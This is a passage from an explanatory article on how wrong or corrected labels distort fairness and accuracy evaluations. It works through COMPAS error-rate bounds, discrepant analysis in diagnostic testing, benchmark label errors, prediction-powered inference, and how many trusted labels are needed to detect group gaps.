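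Other findings are less secure. The company that made COMPAS defended it partly by arguing that people rated high risk were re-arrested at similar rates in both groups, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. With 296 hidden re-offenders, the white figure could be anywhere from 59% to 94%, and it would exceed the Black figure if COMPAS had rated at least 33 of them high risk. The AUC for white defendants, about 0.69 on the arrest labels, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. COMPAS also passed a test of equal calibration on the arrest labels, but 20 hidden re-offenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail.

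*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica's data also include 998 re-offenders who entered the records too late for a two-year follow-up, while leaving out non-re-offenders from the same months. Removing these re-offenders lowers the re-arrest rates to 30% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants but hardly changes the error rates. Repeating the calculation with the reduced counts gives a white FPR of 0.07 to 0.29 and a white FNR of 0.34 to 0.64, so the gaps in both rates remain.

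### Hidden re-offenders in both groups

The assumption that matters most is that Black defendants' labels are correct. Fogliato and colleagues call it implausible in practice and show that the same formulas apply to each group separately. If 12% of each group were hidden re-offenders, the ranges would overlap:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True FPR | 0.05 to 0.29 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
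| True FNR | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.42 |

Either gap could now vanish or change sign, but not both at once. The FPR gap would close only if COMPAS rated nearly all the hidden white re-offenders low risk and nearly all the hidden Black ones high risk. The FNR gap would then be about 0.37, almost twice the observed one.

The evidence on arrests does not justify ignoring this case. In police records of violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar after allowing for differences between states. For assault and robbery, a Black offender may be more likely than a white offender to have a wrong negative label.

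### A corrected test set is one point in the range

Suppose a correction method changes the labels of 296 white defendants from negative to positive. If it picks them at random, about 69 will be people COMPAS rated high risk, and the measured FPR will stay at 0.23. Another method might pick the people to whom a classifier assigns the highest probability of re-offending. If that classifier's predictions largely match COMPAS's, nearly all of the 296 will be people COMPAS rated high risk. The measured FPR will then fall to about 0.04, and the racial gap will rise to 0.40.

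Both methods change the same number of labels, and the four counts fit both results equally well. An evaluator who reports the gap of 0.40 can use the range to show how much of it comes from the correction method. If 296 is the right number of hidden re-offenders and the Black defendants' labels are correct, the counts imply a gap of at least 0.16, and the rest depends on which defendants the method relabels.

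The calculation needs only the four counts for each group and the number of labels changed, so an evaluator could publish it beside any corrected score. In this form, it suits corrections that change labels in one direction, such as the first step of FairLabel, which only turns negative labels positive. If positive labels may be wrong too, the range will usually be wider. The calculation also assumes that the number of changes is correct, so an evaluator who doubts that number should repeat it with other values.

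Statisticians face the same problem when survey answers are missing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people answer a question and 320 of them say yes. The true share of yes answers among all 1,000 is then between 32% and 52%, depending on the 200 who didn't answer. Filling in the missing answers at the rate observed among those who did answer gives 40%. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, shows that such a figure is right only if the average of the filled-in answers matches the average of the missing ones, which can't be checked from the data. He quotes a note on the American Housing Survey in which the US Census Bureau admits that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

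Drawing the missing answers many times doesn't help, because every draw comes from the same assumed distribution. The same applies to label correction. If an evaluator runs a randomised correction method 50 times and gets FPRs between 0.05 and 0.07, that spread reflects the randomness of the method. The range consistent with the data is still 0.04 to 0.29.

### Other biases and other measures

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extend this analysis beyond hidden positives. They consider three problems:

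- Proxy labels record something other than the outcome of interest, as re-arrest does.
- Selection bias arises when the data cover only some of the people who matter, such as borrowers whose loans a bank approved.
- An organisation's other policies can affect the outcome. A bank that charges some customers more interest makes them more likely to default.

All three are common in the data sets that fairness researchers use. Fawkes and colleagues report that 69% of the data sets tied to a real decision have proxy labels and 61% have all three problems. (Their itemised list gives slightly higher shares, nine and eight out of 12.)

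A computer can search for the limits of the fairness measure, which avoids deriving a formula for each case. The user describes how the bias arises and caps it, for instance by assuming that at most 5% of labels are wrong. A solver then looks for the largest and smallest values of the measure that are consistent with the data and these assumptions. On COMPAS, this method reproduced the ranges from the 2020 formulas.

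The researchers then trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 data sets, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints, and calculated how unfair each could really be as the bias grew. Small amounts of bias were often enough to make the original fairness result uninformative. Demographic parity was the most robust measure. Equalized odds was more fragile than the FPR or FNR gap alone, since it takes the larger of the two. Predictive parity measures, which compare how often a given prediction is right in each group, were the most fragile.

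Biases can also combine. Fawkes and colleagues analyzed a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, allowing up to 5% of labels to be proxies and up to 5% of people to be missing. The upper bound on the model's equalized odds gap reached the measure's maximum possible value. Such small shares can have a large effect because a fairness measure may depend on few people. If one group's true positives make up only 4% of a data set, errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

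### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A range that runs from perfect fairness to the worst possible result is too wide to show whether a model is fair, and this is an old complaint. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that in 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when people don't answer a survey. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Fogliato and colleagues likewise call their AUC range "very wide". They add that the extremes are probably too pessimistic, since hidden re-offenders are likely to be spread across the scores.

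Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data and the accepted assumptions establish. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range, so narrowing it requires stronger assumptions. These make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A corrected test set does not avoid this trade-off, because the correction method relies on strong assumptions that are left unstated.

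Modest assumptions can settle a question if they are stated. In the COMPAS example with 296 hidden re-offenders, if the tool flagged them at a rate no higher than the rate for re-offenders whom police caught, and no lower than the rate for white defendants without a new arrest, then h lies between about 69 and 155, the FPR gap between 0.21 and 0.29, and the FNR gap between 0.20 and 0.27. Both gaps are at least as large as the observed ones, and a critic who disagrees can say which assumption to reject.

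An assumption can also narrow a range too far. If an analyst assumes the tool flagged hidden re-offenders exactly as often as those the police caught, the range shrinks to a single point, with a white FPR of 0.16 and an FNR of 0.48. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions like this can give a false sense of security. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others later, so that readers can see which ones the result depends on.

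The ranges are not always wide. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on a medical test's error rates when the reference test is itself imperfect. The limits were "very informative" when applied to data on a rapid COVID-19 test. Even wide ranges can distinguish between models. Fogliato and colleagues compared four classifiers on the COMPAS data, each of which flagged about 30% of defendants. For the two built without a fairness constraint, no arrangement of hidden white re-offenders could make the error rates equal across races, even with an α of 0.2. For the two built to equalize error rates, the rates could be equal once α passed 0.08.

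When someone has to make a decision knowing only a range, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Suppose a court can keep a tool whose true FPR gap is between 0.16 and 0.40, or replace it with one whose gap is known to be 0.25. Keeping the tool could make the gap up to 0.15 larger than replacing it would, while replacing it could make the gap only up to 0.09 larger than keeping it would. By this rule the court should replace the tool, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

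## How should a small number of trusted labels be used?

The most direct way to narrow a range of possible scores is to check whether some of the labels are wrong. An evaluator might be able to pay for a few hundred trusted labels, for example by having specialists re-examine patients or case files. How useful these labels are depends mostly on which items the evaluator sends for checking. Checking only items with suspicious labels can make the score less accurate, while checking a random sample gives an estimate that is right on average and has a known margin of error.

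### Rechecking only the disagreements

Checking only the items on which the model and the label disagree can raise the model's accuracy score but never lower it. These items are an obvious choice because, with two classes, either the model or the label must be wrong. The score rises when the expert sides with the model, because the evaluator then corrects the label, and stays the same when the expert sides with the label. Items on which the model and the label are both wrong are never checked, so they still count as correct.

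Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease. Everyone takes a new test and an older, imperfect one. A reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis, then settles the nine cases where the two tests disagree. The table shows how the new test scores against three sets of labels.

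| Measure | True status | Older test | Older test, disagreements settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| TPR | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| FPR | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The reference standard made no mistakes and reduced the number of wrong labels from 15 to seven, but the measured accuracy moved further from the true value. Before the recheck, the new test lost credit for eight correct results and gained credit for seven errors it shared with the labels, so the measured accuracy was off by only one person. The recheck restored credit for the eight correct results but did not remove credit for the seven shared errors, so the measured accuracy was then off by seven. When the reference standard is always right, the revised accuracy equals the true accuracy plus the proportion of shared errors, in this case 212/220 + 7/220.

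Rechecking only the items where a model and its labels disagree raises the model's score even if the recheck is worthless. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin would raise it. Suppose the model and labels agree on 80 positives and 80 negatives, and disagree on 40 items, 20 in each direction. The measured TPR is 80% and the FPR is 20%. If a coin flip settles each disagreement, about half will be settled in the model's favor, which raises the TPR to about 90% and lowers the FPR to about 10%. An evaluator who uses a second model to settle disagreements gets at least some of this artificial improvement, however bad the second model is.

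Laboratories widely used discrepant analysis to evaluate tests that detect an infection from the organism's DNA. The older method, culture, grows the organism from a sample and can miss real infections. Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that its estimates of specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative, or 1 minus the FPR) had little bias, and typically less than estimates based on culture alone. Hadgu (2001) rejected this in *Discrepant analysis*, using a typical published example to show that the method could overstate both sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity by clinically important amounts. Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease.

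In the FDA's example, settling the disagreements brought the FPR closer to its true value, as the defenders would expect, but increased the error in the TPR from 4.6 percentage points to 11.5. The bias is small when the two tests rarely make the same mistake, which may be true of healthy people tested by two quite different methods. But corrected labels often share the tested model's mistakes, and the evaluator can't find out how often without checking some items on which model and label agree.

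### Flagged labels in ten benchmarks

A milder version of the same problem arises when an algorithm chooses which labels people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviewed ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, the technique used to audit the face masks. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

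On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The share ranged from 15 of 100 in a collection of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 in one of sound clips. From these counts, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average test set are wrong. They call this a lower bound because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

They then measured what the algorithm had missed in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Experts reviewed one unflagged image from every class and one randomly chosen flagged image from each class that had any.

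| Expert's verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong or incomplete | 41.4% | 16.0% |
| of which: the algorithm's suggested label is right instead | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| of which: both labels apply | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| of which: neither label applies | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a faulty label, but 89% of the images were unflagged, so those contained more errors in total. The researchers raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to about 20%. Most of the additional cases are photographs that show two things and could have either label. Even if only images for which the suggested label was clearly right are counted as errors, about 60% of the errors were in unflagged images.

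The choice of items also affects comparisons between models. Correcting the flagged labels hardly changed how 34 models ranked on ImageNet as a whole, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels.

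How the images were selected may explain part of the reversal. An image entered this group only if a ResNet-50 model scored a different label higher and most of the workers agreed with that label. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 itself had two of the biggest gains.

### A random sample and a subtraction

A random sample avoids these problems because it includes agreements and disagreements in their true proportions. Suppose a model scores 0.86 on 10,000 items with corrected labels. The evaluator draws another 400 items at random, corrects their labels in the same way, and obtains a trusted label for each.

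| | Corrected label right | Corrected label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 312 | 8 |
| Model wrong | 48 | 32 |

On these 400 items, the model scores 0.86 against the corrected labels (344 matches) and 0.80 against the trusted ones (320 matches). The corrected labels therefore overstate its accuracy by 0.06. Subtracting this from the score on the 10,000 items gives an estimated accuracy of 0.80.

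The 400 trusted labels would have given 0.80 by themselves, and the benefit of the corrected labels is greater precision. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For the trusted labels alone it is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400), or 0.020. For the combined estimate, the formula is

standard error = √(variance of the error / 400 + variance of the corrected score / 10,000)

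The error is +1 for the 32 items on which the model gets undeserved credit, −1 for the eight on which it loses deserved credit, and 0 for the other 360. Its variance is 0.096, and the variance of the corrected score is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.120. These give a standard error of 0.016 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.83, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trusted labels alone. Without corrected labels, the evaluator would need about 630 trusted labels to get the same precision.

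Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalized it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities. Their method makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise or how accurate they are, so it works even when corrected labels are badly biased. It does have two requirements that matter for an audit:

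- The trusted items must come from the same population as the rest. The simplest version needs a random sample.
- The correction method must not learn from the trusted labels. If it does, it will make fewer mistakes on those items than on others, and the evaluator will subtract too little.

Poor corrected labels can make the combined estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. If 20% of them were wrong, independently of the model's errors, the standard error in the example would be 0.022, which is worse than using the trusted labels alone. A later version of the method prevents this by taking a weighted average of the combined estimate and the trusted-only one, with more weight on the combined estimate when corrected and true scores are closely related. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.73, which reduces the standard error from 0.016 to 0.015.

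An evaluator can still use disagreements to choose which items to check, if the calculation accounts for this. The FDA accepts a design that checks every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, but warns that the ordinary formulas for TPR and FPR are then wrong. To calculate accuracy, the evaluator estimates how often the model is right among agreements and among disagreements, then weights each rate by that group's share of the test set. In the example, the model is right on 90.7% of agreements and 14.3% of disagreements, so its accuracy is 0.86 × 0.907 + 0.14 × 0.143, or 0.80.

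Under this design, assigning about 334 of 400 checks to agreements and 66 to disagreements gives the most precise estimate of the score. Discrepant analysis does nearly the reverse. Agreements make up 86% of the items, and shared errors among them are the largest source of uncertainty about the score. An even split would give a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.015 for the best split.

The people who supply trusted labels should not see the model's answer. Northcutt and colleagues showed reviewers both the original label and the one the algorithm preferred. Online workers chose the algorithm's label as the right replacement for 24.7% of the flagged images. Experts reviewing the same images chose it for only 17.7%, mainly because they more often decided that neither label fitted. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers spent five. Even the experts at first disagreed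 with one another on 23% of the images, so a trusted label may need more than one opinion.

### At most twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that corrected labels, however many there are, often can't replace almost all the trusted ones. The paper is about using language models to judge other models, but the result covers any cheap source of scores, including corrected labels.

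In their setting, each of the model's answers is either right or wrong. The evaluator has trusted scores for n randomly drawn items, and the judge's scores for those items and any number of others. Let b be the model's true score, and AG the share of items on which the judge's score equals the true one. The theorem says that if

0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b

then no unbiased estimator can have less than half the variance of the average of the n trusted scores. The judge's scores are therefore worth at most another n trusted labels, even if there are millions of them. With two classes, AG is the same as the reconstruction score. The limit applies whenever the corrected labels are no more accurate than the model they are testing.

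Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased estimator beats the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, which multiplies the value of the trusted labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between true and judged scores. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the condition holds.

In the worked example, the labels are more accurate than the model (90% against 80%), so the factor of two is not a strict limit. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the paper gives a limit of 2/ε for the weighted method. The labels make half as many mistakes, so the limit is four. The actual ρ² is 0.44, which caps the gain at 1.8. If the labels' errors were equally common but independent of the model's, the cap would be 2.1. So shared errors inflate the original score and also make the corrected labels less useful for fixing it.

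A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 items and matches the corrected labels on 900, but only 810 items are in both groups. The corrected score equals the true accuracy, and 82% of the corrected labels are right. But the model is right on 90% of the items where it matches the label and on 90% of those where it doesn't. Matching the label is therefore uncorrelated with being right, and the corrected labels add nothing to the trusted ones.

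In practice, the effective number of trusted labels usually grew by a factor of less than two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for language models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and for chatbot answers that experts had compared. With right-or-wrong scores, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model under test. In the earlier applications of prediction-powered inference that the paper reviews, the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50%.

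The theorem assumes uniform random sampling, so sampling separately from easy and hard items can do slightly better than its limit. The limit may also not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because a judge can then be far more accurate than the model.

Skipping the trusted labels is risky even for an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better. Suppose the corrected labels are right on 80 of 100 items with two classes. Model A is right on 85 items and model B on 95, and both are right on all 80 correctly labeled items. Model A matches the labels on 95 items because it shares 15 of their errors, while model B matches them on only 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever every model is right on every correctly labeled item. Subtracting the average error in each model's score fixes this. The evaluator can use the same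 trusted labels for both models but has to calculate the error separately for each.

### Judges with bounded error rates

The factor-of-two limit applies to unbiased estimators, so a method that tolerates a little bias might do better. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It estimates three rates together: how often the model fails, how often the judge detects a failure, and how often the judge reports a failure that didn't happen.

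In the example, the model fails on 80 of the 400 trusted items, and the corrected labels mark 48 of those answers as wrong, a detection rate of 60%. They also mark eight of its 320 correct answers as wrong, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. On the 10,000 other items, the labels mark 14% of answers as wrong. If f is the true failure rate, then

0.14 = 0.60f + 0.025(1 − f)

which gives f = 0.20, or an accuracy of 0.80 again. The two error rates come from only 400 items, though, and chance could have made either too high or too low. The method looks for the three numbers that best fit all the data, but keeps each of the judge's error rates within a range calculated from the trusted labels. By default this is a 75% credible interval, which in the example runs from about 54% to 66% for the detection rate and from 2% to 4% for the false alarm rate. With more trusted labels, the ranges narrow automatically.

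Shen and colleagues tested the method on the error rate of a classifier for toxic comments and on how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, including prediction-powered inference. This is a small improvement, equivalent to reducing a standard error from 0.016 to about 0.015. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group worked better, lowering mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and more than 30% on the chatbot's answers. The gains were largest with the fewest trusted labels.

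The theory shows that trusted labels mostly provide information about the judge's mistakes. If the evaluator already knew the judge's error rates exactly, the trusted labels would be 1 + (N/n)ρ² times as useful, where N is the number of judged items. This factor grows without limit as N increases. In the example it would be about 12, so 400 trusted labels would be as useful as roughly 4,800.

The labels' error rates depend on the model under test, so rates from an earlier audit may not hold for a new model. A model that shares more errors with the labels has a lower detection rate. Shen and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about the error rates causes a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, the assumed false alarm rate matters most. For a model that fails 5% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much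 as the same error in the detection rate.

### A sample for each group

An overall audit can give the right overall accuracy and still miss a gap between groups. Suppose the 0.86 in the example applies to both group A, with 80% of the people, and group B, with 20%. The corrected labels overstate accuracy by 0.04 in group A and 0.14 in group B, for a weighted average of 0.06. Subtracting that average from both groups' scores gives 0.80 for each, but the true accuracies are 0.82 for group A and 0.72 for group B.

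To find the gap of 0.10, the evaluator has to subtract each group's own error. But a simple random sample of 400 contains only about 80 people from group B. With the trusted labels alone, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.055, so a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.01 to 0.21 and include zero. Drawing 200 people from each group instead reduces the standard error to 0.042, so the interval excludes zero. The evaluator can still report overall accuracy by weighting each group's result by the group's real size.

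A gap in false positive rates needs more labels, because only people who are truly negative count towards it. Let F_A and F_B be the two groups' true FPRs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a standard significance test at the 5% level, using trusted labels alone, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [F_A(1 − F_A) + F_B(1 − F_B)] / (F_A − F_B)²

true negatives from each group. The last column below assumes that half the people in each group are truly negative.

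| True FPRs | Gap | True negatives needed per group | Trusted labels needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.10 | 290 | 1,160 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.05 | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.02 | 6,510 | 26,000 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,320 | 9,300 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. A few hundred trusted labels can reveal a large difference in how a model treats two groups, but they can't rule out a small one. The last row is closer to a fraud detector, where one group's honest customers might face twice as many false alarms as the other's. Since nearly all customers are honest, the total would be about 4,700 labels instead of 9,300.

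Corrected labels could reduce these numbers, but probably not by much. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns an average score, and an FPR is harder to estimate because the number of true negatives is also uncertain. If a similar limit holds for FPRs, labels that are no more accurate than the model would at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. An evaluator could also treat the groups as separate strata in the method of Shen and colleagues and estimate the judge's error rates for each group, but each group would still need enough trusted labels to do so.

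Looking for true negatives only among people whose corrected label is negative might save money, but it would miss the true negatives whom the correction method labelled positive. The model may have wrongly flagged many of them. In the earlier example of a disappearing gap, checking all 80 people still labelled negative in the second group would confirm every label but give an FPR of 0.125 instead of the true 0.30.
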